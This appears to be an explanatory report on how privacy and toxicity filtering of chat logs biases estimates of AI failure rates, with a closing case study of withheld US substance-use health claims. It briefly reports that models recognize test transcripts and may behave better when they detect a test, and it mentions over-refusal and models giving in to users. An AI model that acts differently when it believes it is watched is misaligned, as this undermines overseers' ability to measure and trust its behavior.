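# How removing sensitive conversations from evaluation samples distorts estimates of AI behavior in use

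## How conversations are sampled, cleaned and graded, and where error enters

Developers of AI chatbots estimate how often their models fail by grading samples of the conversations people have with them. All of a system's conversations with users make up its production traffic, and the ones that are graded make up the evaluation sample. Real conversations contain names, diagnoses, debts and confessions, so developers and researchers often remove or alter some of the records before grading starts. This is called sanitizing, whether the purpose is to protect the people in the records or to keep sensitive material out of the evaluation. If the model fails more often in the removed conversations than in the remaining ones, the measured failure rate will be too low, and if it fails less often in them, the rate will be too high. Statisticians call this error selection bias.

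### Why developers grade real conversations

The alternative to sampling real conversations is to test a model on prompts written or chosen for the purpose, usually because they looked likely to provoke a failure. Such tests are a poor guide to how often a failure happens in ordinary use, though OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) still recommends them for dangers that are rare and severe. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, also from OpenAI, reports that 6.7% of GPT-5.4's answers contained disallowed sexual content on a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, compared with about 0.11% in production traffic.

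Models also tend to recognize written tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the transcripts from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

Only the developer holds the logs, so outsiders rely on conversations that people volunteer. The best known collection is WildChat, a million public conversations from users who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to share their transcripts. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, thought that volunteers might hold back their more sensitive uses, which would bias the sample before any filtering. Estimates from WildChat were nonetheless within a factor of about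 three of OpenAI's production failure rates on average.

### From logs to a score

Williams and colleagues follow the usual steps. They draw user messages uniformly at random from eligible recent traffic and keep each conversation up to that message. Software strips out account identifiers and other identifying details. To forecast how an unreleased model will behave, they have it write a new answer to the old conversation. To measure a model already in use, they keep its original answer. A grader, in this case the AI model GPT-5 Thinking, then labels the last answer as a failure or not, using fixed written instructions for each type of failure. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of answers graded. For GPT-5.4 in production, the rate per 100,000 answers was 3.7 for unsafe help with self-harm, 63.4 for harassment and 322.3 for made-up facts.

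Conversations are sampled at random, which introduces error that shrinks as the sample grows. Graders also make mistakes, so Williams and colleagues describe their rates as the output of a fixed procedure that "may be imperfect". The remaining error comes from anything done to the records before grading.

### Four kinds of exclusion

Eligibility rules determine which traffic can enter the sample. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, the Enterprise version, the coding product Codex and traffic from outside software that calls the models directly. For technical reasons, they also excluded every conversation with a file attached. Rules like these mainly narrow the traffic that a rate describes, and the rate can still be accurate for that traffic. Williams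 and colleagues present theirs as most representative of the filtered traffic, so a reader who takes it as the rate across everything the model does is mistaken.

Dropping a conversation means removing all of it because of what it contains. The French government runs compar:IA, a public site where people compare chatbots. Its maintainers don't publish conversations in which an AI detector finds personal data (information that could identify someone), which make up about 5% of the total. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) explain in *compar:IA* that they considered replacing only the identifying words, but that this can miss some of them, distort the meaning or leave a person recognizable anyway.

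Other filters remove many more conversations. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), a study of how earlier turns in a conversation affect an AI's answers, excluded conversations that were not in English, were flagged for personal data, or touched on self-harm or high-stakes medical, legal and financial requests. Together with rules on length and format, these exclusions reduced 1,477 conversations from a commercial source to 544. The researchers wanted to protect privacy and avoid the cost of specialist review. The sample may be adequate for their question, but it would be useless for estimating how often a model gives dangerous medical advice.

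Masking keeps a conversation in the sample but replaces the identifying words. In the ChatGPT histories that volunteers donated for *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), software replaced names, places and phone numbers with generic tags such as PERSON and LOCATION. This may change the model's answer or the grade it receives. For example, someone who asks which nearby hospital treats strokes will get a different answer if the town's name has been replaced with a tag.

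An aggregation threshold removes small groups from the final results. A group of conversations appears in the report only if it contains at least a set number of conversations or users. If the minimum is 1,000 conversations and only 300 concern an uncommon medicine, the breakdown omits those 300 even if the model failed in every one. The overall failure rate can also be distorted if the analyst calculated it after removing the small groups.

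The arithmetic below is for dropping conversations. It also applies to eligibility rules and thresholds whenever someone generalizes the result to all traffic. Masking alters the text of records rather than removing them, so measuring its error requires experiments.

### The bias formula

Let f be the share of traffic that a filter drops, r_kept the failure rate among the conversations that remain, and r_dropped the rate among those that are gone. The true failure rate r is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

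r = (1 − f) × r_kept + f × r_dropped

The evaluator measures only r_kept. Subtracting the true rate from it gives r_kept − (1 − f) × r_kept − f × r_dropped, which simplifies to

error = r_kept − r = f × (r_kept − r_dropped)

Survey researchers have long used the same formula for the bias caused by people who do not answer. A National Academies Press text gives it as the nonresponse rate multiplied by the difference between the averages of respondents and nonrespondents.

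Because the error is a product, even a large f causes no error if the two groups fail equally often, while a small f can cause a large error if their failure rates differ greatly. Survey evidence supports this. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the share of people missing and the size of the bias. It also compares a quick poll with a 25% response rate to a more rigorous one that reached 50%, and the results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items. A developer who discloses only that a filter removed 5% of conversations therefore omits the more informative factor, which is the difference in failure rates between the removed and retained conversations.

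In an invented example, a developer has 100,000 conversations and a filter drops 5% of them. The model fails in 0.1% of the kept conversations and 2% of the dropped ones.

| | Conversations | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 95,000 | 0.1% | 95 |
| Dropped | 5,000 | 2% | 100 |
| All traffic | 100,000 | 0.195% | 195 |

The developer reports a failure rate of 0.1%, but the true rate is 0.195%, nearly twice as high. The formula gives the same gap: 0.05 × (0.1% − 2%) = −0.095 percentage points. Of the 195 failures, 100 occurred in the 5% of traffic that nobody graded.

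When failures are rare, the ratio between the two rates matters most. Dividing the first formula by r_kept shows that the true rate is the measured rate multiplied by (1 − f) + f × k, where k is how many times more often the dropped conversations fail. With 5% dropped, a k of 3 makes the true rate only 10% higher than the measured one. A k of 20 gives the factor of 1.95 in the example, and a k of 100 gives almost 6. Once k passes 19, the dropped 5% contains more than half of all failures.

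The share of conversations dropped may also be well above 5%. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports that 34.5% of 1.24 million ChatGPT messages contained personal information that users had volunteered. The number of whole conversations a strict filter would remove depends on whether these messages are concentrated in a few conversations or spread across many.

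### Why a larger sample does not help

In the example, the usual 95% confidence interval around the measured rate runs from about 0.08% to 0.12%, which excludes the true rate of 0.195%. If the developer collects ten million conversations instead and applies the same filter, the interval narrows to between 0.098% and 0.102%, but the error from filtering stays the same because f and the two failure rates haven't changed. The original 95,000 graded conversations give an estimate with about the same typical error as 2,100 conversations drawn at random from unfiltered traffic. Collecting ten million raises that equivalent sample size to fewer than 2,200.

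In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) proved more generally that the error of any sample average is exactly the product of three quantities: the correlation between having a trait and ending up in the data, a term that depends on what fraction of the population the data cover, and the spread of the trait in the population. The number of records matters only through that fraction. Even a tiny correlation can make a large sample much less accurate. Meng estimated a correlation of −0.005 for support for Donald Trump in a large survey before the 2016 US election, which was enough to make 2.3 million responses no better than a random sample of about 400.

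Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination could be checked against an official count. In May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with up to 250,000 responses a week put the share of vaccinated US adults at 70%, when the true figure was 53%, according to Harvard (2021). Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues calculated in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* that in April the survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. A much more carefully recruited panel with about 1,000 responses per round was off by 4.2 points in May. The same pattern appeared in a poll of the 2024 US presidential election. According to *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), its estimates for Trump were within the expected range in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but more than ten standard deviations off in states with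 the largest samples, such as California and Texas.

### What the kept conversations allow one to conclude

Suppose the developer in the example knows only that 5% of conversations were removed. The failure rate among the removed conversations could be anything from 0% to 100%. If it is 0%, the true rate for all traffic is 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.095%. If it is 100%, the true rate is 0.095% + 5% = 5.095%. Ignoring sampling error, every rate in this range fits the data equally well.

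Horowitz and Manski (1995) derived bounds of this kind for survey nonresponse, as an alternative to untestable assumptions about the missing people. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, rederive them and show that they are sharp, meaning that no narrower range is valid without further information. For a yes-or-no outcome, the range is as wide as the missing share, here five percentage points.

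If a filter drops 5% of conversations and the measured failure rate among the rest is 0.1%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.095% to about 5.1%. When failures are this rare, dropping conversations can make a model look only slightly worse than it is, but up to 51 times better. A limit on the failure rate among the dropped conversations narrows this range considerably. For example, if that rate is at most ten times the rate among the kept conversations, the true rate is at most 0.145%. Setting such a limit requires evidence about the dropped conversations, which the filter has removed from the sample.

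### Missing at random and missing not at random

How much an analyst can learn about missing records from the remaining ones depends on why the records are missing. Statisticians call records "missing at random" when the chance of losing one depends only on features the analyst still knows, such as language or topic, and not otherwise on the outcome. For example, a filter might drop half of all medical conversations and a tenth of the rest, choosing at random within each group. Medical conversations will then be underrepresented, and if they fail more often than others, the raw failure rate will be too low. But the remaining medical conversations still represent the removed ones, so weighting can correct the overall rate. The National Research Council describes a US education survey in which women were more likely than men to respond, and weighting by sex solved the problem.

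Records are "missing not at random" when the chance of losing one still depends on the outcome after the analyst accounts for every known feature. In an example from Chen and colleagues, whether customers leave a rating depends on the rating they would have given. Weighting by known features does not correct the resulting bias. For example, surveys overstate volunteering because people who volunteer are more likely to respond. A source cited by the National Research Council found the same gap within demographic groups, so the conventional adjustments failed.

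A privacy filter runs before grading and has no access to the grade, but its removals can still be related to the grade because it acts on the same text that makes a conversation hard or easy for the model. Among medical conversations, a personal-data filter will tend to remove those in which the user gave an age, a list of medicines and the name of a doctor, and these may well be the ones where a wrong answer is easiest to give. If the filter also scans the model's replies, a failure can itself trigger the removal, as when a model reveals a private person's home address. Where a filter removes an entire topic, as the rules in *Beyond the Final Prompt* do with high-stakes medical requests, reweighting can't correct the estimate because no conversations of that kind remain to be given extra weight.

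Removing sensitive conversations can make the estimated failure rate too high or too low. Many conversations with personal data are easy, such as a request to tidy up a cover letter with the applicant's name and address at the top. If the dropped 5% in the worked example failed at a rate of 0.02%, the true rate would be 0.096%, and the reported 0.1% would be slightly too high. Nonresponse also biases surveys in both directions. Surveys overestimate volunteering, but a Belgian health survey with a 61% response rate produced an estimate of poor health 19% below that of the census, which almost everyone answered. One filter can bias different estimates in opposite directions, for example by hiding failures in medical advice while making the model look worse at editing letters.

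### When the error cancels between two models

Developers often care less about the failure rate than about whether a new model is better than the old one. If the same filter applies to both models, the errors cancel when one measured rate is subtracted from the other, as long as f and the gap between r_kept and r_dropped are the same for both. If instead the new model halves the failure rate in both kept and dropped conversations, the measured ratio is right but the measured difference is too small.

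The comparison is misleading when the new model's gains differ between kept and dropped conversations. In the example, the old model fails in 0.1% of kept conversations and 2% of dropped ones. If the new model fails in 0.08% and 3%, the developer sees the failure rate fall by a fifth, while the rate across all traffic rises from 0.195% to 0.226%. This pattern is plausible because a team that tunes a model against its evaluation sample gets no feedback from the dropped conversations.

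Comparisons over time can also be distorted if f changes, for instance because a more capable model attracts more medical questions. In the vaccine survey, the error grew from a few percentage points in January 2021 to 17 in May, so the survey overstated the increase as well as the level. *Big data, big problems* (2021), the survey team's reply, accepts that the survey overestimated vaccination. It argues, however, that a rise in Meng's correlation need not mean that the sampling had become worse, and that the correlation cannot settle whether a survey is fit for tracking trends. That is a fair point about the correlation, but the official count still showed this survey's trend to be wrong.

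### Frequency and severity

A failure rate counts all failures equally, so an invented book title and an encouraging answer to someone planning suicide each add one to the total. Williams and colleagues reported that made-up facts were 87 times as common as unsafe help with self-harm in GPT-5.4's traffic. A filter that removed all the self-harm failures would therefore hardly change a combined count of the two.

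Changing one number in the worked example shows that a filter can barely affect the measured failure rate and still hide most of the harm. Suppose the 5,000 dropped conversations contain 6 failures instead of 100. The true rate is then 101 in 100,000 and the measured rate is 100, so the filter hardly distorts the estimate of frequency. But suppose each of those 6 failures does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one. Counting an ordinary failure as one unit of harm, the 95 failures in the kept conversations and the 6 in the dropped ones add up to 95 + 600 = 695 units. An evaluator scaling up from the kept conversations would estimate 100. The weight of one hundred is arbitrary, but any serious attempt to rank failures by harm will include some large weights, and these will often fall on the subjects people most want to keep private.

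Rare failures are hard to measure even without a filter. Sheahan and Carroll note that a failure needs a true rate of roughly 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000 conversations. OpenAI puts the lowest rate its own method can measure at about one in 200,000 messages. More data can lower those limits, but it won't reveal a failure that occurs only in conversations the filter drops. Unless someone finds a way to grade those conversations, written tests are the only evidence about such a failure.

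## What personal-data filters remove from chat logs

The error from dropping conversations depends on how many a filter removes and how differently the model behaves in them. In three collections of real chat logs, researchers found personal data in over 70% of users' queries, 34.5% of messages and about 5% of conversations. The users differed between collections, but much of the variation in these figures probably comes from how broadly the researchers defined personal data.

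### WildChat and its cleaning

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected WildChat's volunteered ChatGPT conversations by offering free chatbots running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) explains that visitors needed no account and entered no personal details, but first had to accept an agreement on how the project would collect, use and share their conversations. The million-conversation version covers April 2023 to May 2024. Each record includes the user's country and a scrambled form of the IP address, which lets researchers guess which conversations came from the same person.

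WildChat's free access without an account affects who uses it. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspected that some people used it to mask their activity or avoid a ban by OpenAI, which would make erotic stories and forbidden requests too common in the data. Sheahan and Carroll worried instead that volunteers hold back their sensitive uses. Both may be true of different users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, reports huge spikes in daily conversations and IP addresses in the later part of a version of WildChat that runs to July 2025. The study used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of these spikes.

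The maintainers cleaned the text with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that finds personal data mainly by fixed rules. According to Mireshghallah and colleagues, it often misses data in an unexpected format. The maintainers later made a much larger cut, for toxicity rather than personal data. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that they removed 1.54 million toxic conversations, almost a third of the total, from the public version of the enlarged collection and left 3.20 million. When the model wrote the toxic text, the removed conversation is itself a safety failure. If a model failed ten times as often in the removed conversations as in the others, a failure rate measured on the public version would understate the true rate by a factor of almost four.

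### What a detector flagged in 5,000 conversations

*Trust No Bot* examines how much personal data remained in WildChat after the first cleaning. Mireshghallah and colleagues randomly sampled 5,000 English conversations, taking at most one per IP address so that a few heavy users wouldn't dominate. They ran Microsoft Azure's personal-data detector on the text and used GPT-4 to label each conversation by task and by sensitive topic.

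The detector found personal data in more than 70% of queries. Most of it was names of people and organizations, while email, physical and IP addresses were among the rarest types. A company's name is not personal data under most definitions, and a person's name may belong to a politician or a character in a story. The 70% is therefore a better estimate of how much a strict filter would remove than of how many people the data exposed. But when the researchers checked the rarer types by hand, almost all the labels were correct and many of the details belonged to real people.

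One study unexpectedly found personal data in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. People paste in whole emails to translate, and source files often begin with the programmer's name and address. Still, these rates are below the overall rate of more than 70%. If an evaluator drops every query the detector flags, the sample keeps fewer than 30% of all queries, but 52% of translation requests and 84% of code-editing requests. If the percentages count the same flags, translation's share of the sample grows by a factor of at least 1.7 and code editing's by at least 2.8.

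Other tasks must then make up a smaller share of the sample, most likely story writing and role-play, where the detector found people's names most often. Users also frequently ask for erotic content in these tasks. Such a filter would therefore replace much of the traffic in which a model might write disallowed sexual text with requests to fix code. The measured rate of that failure would presumably fall, even though the model had not changed.

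### Harmless tasks dropped and intimate ones kept

Mireshghallah and colleagues found many cases in which a detector flagged text that exposed nobody, and many in which it missed text that the writer would hate to see published.

Computer code caused many of the false alarms. The detector labeled ordinary expressions such as "object.id" as web addresses, and occasionally labeled pieces of code as organizations. None of the strings it labeled as international bank account numbers were bank account numbers. Most were access tokens, the secret keys that let a program use an online service, so removing them was still sensible. The researchers ignored the labels for passport numbers, national identity numbers and bank codes because so many were mistaken, although one of the labeled passport numbers was real.

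Fiction is harder to filter than code because stories are full of names, ages and places, and a detector can't distinguish an invented character called Sofia from a real Sofia the user knows. Dropping every story that contains a name removes a great deal of harmless writing, but keeping them all will sometimes mean publishing a sexual fantasy about a real person.

Personal-data filters can also miss sensitive conversations that contain no name or number. Almost 15% of the queries touched on a sensitive subject, such as sexual preferences or drug use, that falls outside the usual categories of personal data. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for very small doses, and the detector flagged nothing. It flagged fewer than half of the conversations on several sensitive topics, including hobbies and fan communities. The 15% is approximate because GPT-4 assigned the topics,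 and its labels were right about 87% of the time when the researchers checked them.

Some intimate conversations get past the filter, which helps evaluators because they can still grade them. But these conversations are not representative of all intimate conversations. A question about a drug is likely to get through on its own, but not if it includes the user's name, clinic and prescriptions. The filter therefore removes conversations that an evaluation needs and still does not fully protect users' privacy.

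*Trust No Bot* dates from 2024, and newer detectors may make fewer of these mistakes. It also covers only English conversations, because the researchers' tools were built for English text. English accounts for only 46% of the million conversations in WildChat. A detector that works badly in a language will leave more personal data in the sample, flag more harmless text, or both. *DialogPII* (Roller, Czehmann and colleagues, 2026) provides a multilingual set of invented dialogues for developing and testing detectors. These dialogues don't expose anyone's personal data, but a detector that scores well on them may still do poorly on the misspelled, half-pasted text that people type into chatbots.

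### A public collection that drops whole conversations

On compar:IA, a French government site, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site opened in October 2024 and by February 2026 had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the text in French. Visitors don't create accounts, so the maintainers hold little information about them and can protect their privacy only by filtering what they wrote.

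The maintainers drop the roughly 5% of conversations in which their AI detector finds personal data, along with the votes and reactions. Termignon and colleagues have doubts about masking, and they also argue that dropping everything makes it easier to comply with the EU's data protection law. They run a public form for reporting personal data that the filter missed, so that they can remove it by hand. The form can't help recover harmless conversations that the filter dropped by mistake, because nobody outside the project can notice that they are missing.

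The project's descriptions of its filtering conflict. The dataset's page on a Mozilla Foundation site, compar:IA (2026), says that the project uses automated detection to "identify and anonymize" personal information, and that the maintainers don't filter out toxic or sensitive content. In their paper, Termignon and colleagues say that they don't try to mask anything and that their detector looks for "personal or sensitive information". The difference matters to anyone evaluating a model on the data, because conversations that are removed instead of masked can't be graded. The paper's account is more detailed and includes the share removed, so it is probably more reliable.

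A similar filter could remove more than 5% of a developer's own traffic. Schools and universities use compar:IA widely, and its two largest subject categories (education, and science and technology) cover 32% of the labels given to prompts, while health accounts for 3.2%. A pupil trying the site in class has little reason to paste in a medical letter or a payslip. The filter would probably remove a far larger share of conversations from an assistant that people use to write emails.

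The missing votes can also affect comparisons between models. compar:IA ranks models by how often users prefer their answers, but the public data has no votes on conversations that contain personal data. If one model is unusually good at redrafting a letter to a landlord, with the names and address included, a ranking recalculated from the public data will underrate it.

### Personal information in donated histories

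*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* uses complete ChatGPT histories donated in February 2026 by paid online workers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. An AI model checked all 1,242,109 user messages for twenty types of personal information and found some in 428,865 of them, or 34.5%. This count covers every donated message, while the rest of the study covers only the 1,057 users who remained after the researchers removed messages that stated the user's own traits and people with very short histories.

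The definition was very broad. Under its instructions, the model had to assume that whatever users asked about concerned them, unless they clearly said otherwise, so a pupil's homework question about diabetes could count as health information. Job and education accounted for 25% of the flagged messages, lifestyle and habits for 19%, and mental state, personality and mood for 12%. Only 2% of the flagged messages, or 0.7% of all messages, were labeled as personal identifiers. Each message received a single label, so some messages in other categories may contain identifiers too. Even so, the gap between the 34.5% of messages flagged overall and the 0.7% labeled as identifiers suggests how much the definition can change what a filter removes.

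The subjects of flagged messages also varied by country. Mental state accounted for 16.9% of flagged messages from Brazil but 5% to 10% elsewhere. Location was unusually common in Nigeria, as were work and education in Pakistan. A filter aimed at one of these subjects may therefore remove more messages from some countries than from others, although these figures are shares of flagged messages, not of all messages.

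Dropping every conversation that contains a flagged message can remove much more than 34.5% of conversations. If every message had an independent 34.5% chance of being flagged, 72% of conversations with three user messages would contain at least one flag, as would 88% of those with five. Real flags are likely to cluster, because someone who mentions an illness tends to keep discussing it, so the true shares would be lower. Longer conversations will still tend to be removed more often. An evaluator looking for failures that develop over many turns, such as a model gradually giving in to a user's demands, would lose many of the conversations that could contain them.

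An evaluator also could not avoid the problem by using only part of each history. The typical donor revealed something personal within the first 14% of messages, and the flags continued at a fairly steady pace after that, with an average of 52% falling in the first half of a history.

### Guessing who the users are after filtering

Removing explicit personal statements did not make the donors anonymous. The researchers removed every message their filter flagged as stating the user's own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then used Llama-3.3-70B, an AI model that anyone can download, to guess each user's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of a group's members the model finds with the share of its guesses for that group that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

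| | Llama's score | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

When the model got a user's country or gender right, the first 5% of the user's history was typically enough. The filter removed users' statements about themselves but left some obvious clues, such as the language they wrote in. Most of the Brazilians were identifiable because they wrote in Portuguese.

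The guesses were much worse for some groups. Llama correctly classified only half of the 360 women and classified 165 of them as men, often because they had asked technical questions. It placed only 53% of Pakistani users and 75% of Nigerian users in the right country. It placed many of the others in the United States or Britain, citing their fluent English or technical skill. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. The donors were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than most people in their countries, so these error rates may not hold for other users.

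This is a problem for evaluators as well as donors. A developer without demographic records might use such guesses to check whether a model fails women or older people more often. With errors like these, many women's conversations would count toward men's failure rate, which would tend to hide a real difference between the two. There would be no estimate for users over 45, because the guesses would put them all in younger groups.

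### From chat logs to benchmarks

Researchers usually work with a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts for comparing models, rather than grading raw logs. Personal data is only one of many reasons for leaving a conversation out of a benchmark.

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) draws its tasks from WildChat. The researchers removed very short and very long queries, conversations with more than five turns, and non-English conversations. They also removed toxic conversations, because they wanted to test ability rather than content moderation. They then dropped near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device. Three AI models rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the researchers discarded those that all three found easy. They sampled from the rest so that the mix of task types resembled WildChat's, and human reviewers took out tasks that made no sense.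 Matching the task types restores the balance between, say, coding and creative writing, but not the toxic requests or long conversations removed from each type.

Arena-Hard starts from prompts that people typed into Chatbot Arena, a site that works much like compar:IA. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, removed duplicates, conversations with more than one turn and text in other languages, then grouped the rest by topic. GPT-4-Turbo scored each prompt by how many of seven qualities it had, including specificity, domain knowledge and the need for technical accuracy. The researchers discarded prompts that scored below six and topics with a low average. They also made sure that the final set contained no personal data or offensive content, but the quality score had probably already removed most personal conversations, because few people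 who ask for relationship advice phrase it as a technical problem. One of the paper's examples of a low-scoring topic is "Flirty Texting Strategies".

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of these benchmarks and applies the most thorough privacy measures. The researchers began with sessions from a Chinese AI assistant in which the user had given negative feedback. They used word lists to screen for seven kinds of risky content, including drugs and self-harm, scanned the text for personal data, and had a small AI model rewrite every query to remove any remaining identifying details. Ten people later reviewed the sessions, and the researchers excluded any that even one reviewer had flagged for safety or privacy. The benchmark has 125 cases of emotional conversation and 85 about health and wellness. A good score on these cases is weak evidence of how a model responds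 to a user who mentions suicide, because the screening was designed to catch such conversations.

*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) studies failures in the English part of WildChat, after excluding conversations that the dataset marks as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify. It also excludes conversations in which the model refused immediately, usually because the input was invalid. But some immediate refusals are mistakes, such as declining a harmless medical question, and a sample without them will make a model look less overcautious than it is.

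| | Starting set | Published counts along the way | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | over 1 million conversations | 1,500 tasks sampled after filtering | 1,024 tasks |
| Li and colleagues | 200,000 prompts | 4,000 topics, of which over 500 scored high enough | 500 prompts |
| Hong and colleagues | 71,221 sessions | 58.5% of sessions passed a quality check by AI models | 1,000 cases |
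| *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* | 1,039,785 conversations | 478,498 in English | 100,000 conversations |

The drop from the first column to the last exaggerates the filtering, because part of it comes from random sampling, which causes no bias. An evaluator needs to know how many sessions each filter removed, and most of these counts are unpublished. Hong and colleagues, for instance, give no figure for the safety screen, so a reader can't tell whether it removed a handful of sessions or thousands.

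Selecting prompts this way makes sense when the aim is to rank models. Li and colleagues applied their method to WildChat and compared the selected prompts with 250 drawn from it at random. The model ranking from the selected prompts correlated at 0.92 with the one based on human votes, compared with 0.46 for the random prompts. Easy questions don't separate good models from slightly better ones. But a set that is good for ranking can be useless for estimating how often a model fails in ordinary use. Removing easy questions may raise the measured failure rate, while removing toxic and personal ones lowers it.

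### Failure rates in the dropped conversations

These studies report the share of conversations removed, or at least a range for it, and give some idea of the subjects affected. None grades the same model on both the conversations a filter keeps and those it drops, so the difference in failure rates, which determines the direction of the error, remains unknown.

The error in a measured failure rate depends heavily on the share of conversations dropped. If a model fails three times as often in dropped conversations as in kept ones, the true failure rate is 10% higher than the measured rate when 5% of conversations are dropped, as on compar:IA. It is 69% higher when 34.5% are dropped and 140% higher when 70% are.

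compar:IA may offer the easiest way to measure how failure rates differ. Termignon and colleagues keep the raw dataset on Hugging Face with access restricted to research. If it includes the excluded 5%, an approved researcher could have an AI grader judge answers from both groups with the same instructions and publish only the two failure rates. The users' votes would allow a second comparison, of whether people prefer different models when their questions contain personal details.

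## Substance-use records withheld from US health research data

In health research, unlike with chat logs, researchers can estimate how much the dropped records differed from the kept ones, because a US agency removed a class of records from files they had used for decades. In late 2013, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began leaving every claim with a code for a substance-use disorder out of its research files. Claims are bills on which a hospital or doctor lists a patient's diagnoses and treatments by code. CMS collects them from Medicare, which mainly insures people over 65, and Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes. Frakt and Bagley (2015) objected in *Protection or Harm?*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that the removal blocked research on how to improve care for the patients it was supposed to protect.

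### The confidentiality rule

The confidentiality rules for addiction treatment, known as 42 CFR Part 2, date from 1975. The law behind them allows qualified researchers to see patients' records without consent, but a 1987 revision required the director of a treatment program to approve each release. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor, explained on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist why this was a problem for CMS. CMS does not count as a program under the rules because it does not diagnose or treat addiction. It is a "third party payer", which must keep records confidential and has no exception for research. An insurer therefore could not share records with a researcher, even if the clinic it had paid could. Bagley suspected that nobody had thought about insurers in the 1970s, when few people could analyze huge sets of claims.

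CMS had released the claims for years because its research files contained no names, addresses or social security numbers. Its press office explained the change in a reply that Frakt printed in *CMS's statement about data withholding*. Researchers had started asking for identifiable records they could link to other data, and the growing number of outside data sources made patients easier to identify. In 2013 the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), which is responsible for the rules, advised CMS not to release research files containing addiction treatment records without patients' consent.

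CMS did not announce the change. According to The Incidental Economist's *How much Medicare data are being withheld anyway?*, none of the senior researchers Frakt consulted knew about the deletion when they received their files.

### How many claims disappeared, and why whole ones

Frakt and Bagley reported that CMS withheld about 4.5% of inpatient Medicare claims and 8% of inpatient Medicaid claims. Bagley and Frakt's *In NEJM* gives newer Medicare figures of 6.43% for 2013 and 6.8% for 2014, which came out while the journal was preparing their article.

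A much smaller share of claims disappeared outside inpatient care. According to The Incidental Economist, an unnamed analyst applied the list of suppressed codes to Medicare files from 2011, which were still complete, and found the codes in about 5% of inpatient claims, 1% of institutional outpatient claims and 0.5% of physician claims. The analyst then searched the 2012 files for the same codes and found almost none, so a single listed code was evidently enough to remove a claim.

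A hospital claim has a primary diagnosis (the main reason for the stay) and often several secondary ones. Frakt's *A new spreadsheet reveals more about what research data CMS withholds* quotes a contractor's spreadsheet that describes two ways to apply the withholding rule. The milder option removed a claim if it listed an addiction treatment or had addiction as the primary diagnosis. The "conservative" option, which the contractor generally used, also removed claims on which addiction was only a secondary diagnosis. WHYY's *Researchers call for U.S. to end addiction-data blackout* gives the example of a patient hospitalized with a broken leg who also has a diagnosis of alcoholism. Removing that patient's claim also removes the record of the broken leg.

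Removing only the substance-use code from a claim would have kept the record of the broken leg, but it might not have hidden the addiction, because the treatments still listed on the claim can reveal it. The maintainers of compar:IA drop whole conversations partly for a similar reason. CMS may also have removed many claims that the rules did not cover. Part 2 applies to federally assisted programs that present themselves as offering addiction care, not to every hospital where a doctor notes that a patient drinks too much. Searching for codes was presumably easier than establishing each provider's legal status.

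### The effect on other diagnoses

Kathryn Rough and colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital measured the effect in a research letter in JAMA in March 2016. They used Medicaid files covering 63 million inpatient and 13.6 billion outpatient claims. Substance-use claims were present in the files for 2000 to 2006 but missing from those for 2007 to 2010, because CMS had also removed claims from some years before the policy began. (MDedge's news report on the letter, *Privacy measure inadvertently suppresses substance abuse data*, mistakenly dates the policy to 2007.) The researchers compared the recorded rates of six conditions that often accompany addiction and four that have no particular connection with it.

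| Condition | Fall in recorded inpatient rate | Estimated frequency in removed claims, relative to kept claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | 57% | 15 times |
| Tobacco use | 51% | 12 times |
| Cirrhosis | 49% | 11 times |
| Depression | 38% | 7 times |
| Anxiety | 27% | 4 times |
| HIV | 24% | 4 times |
| Type 2 diabetes, stroke, hypertension, kidney disease | No appreciable change | – |

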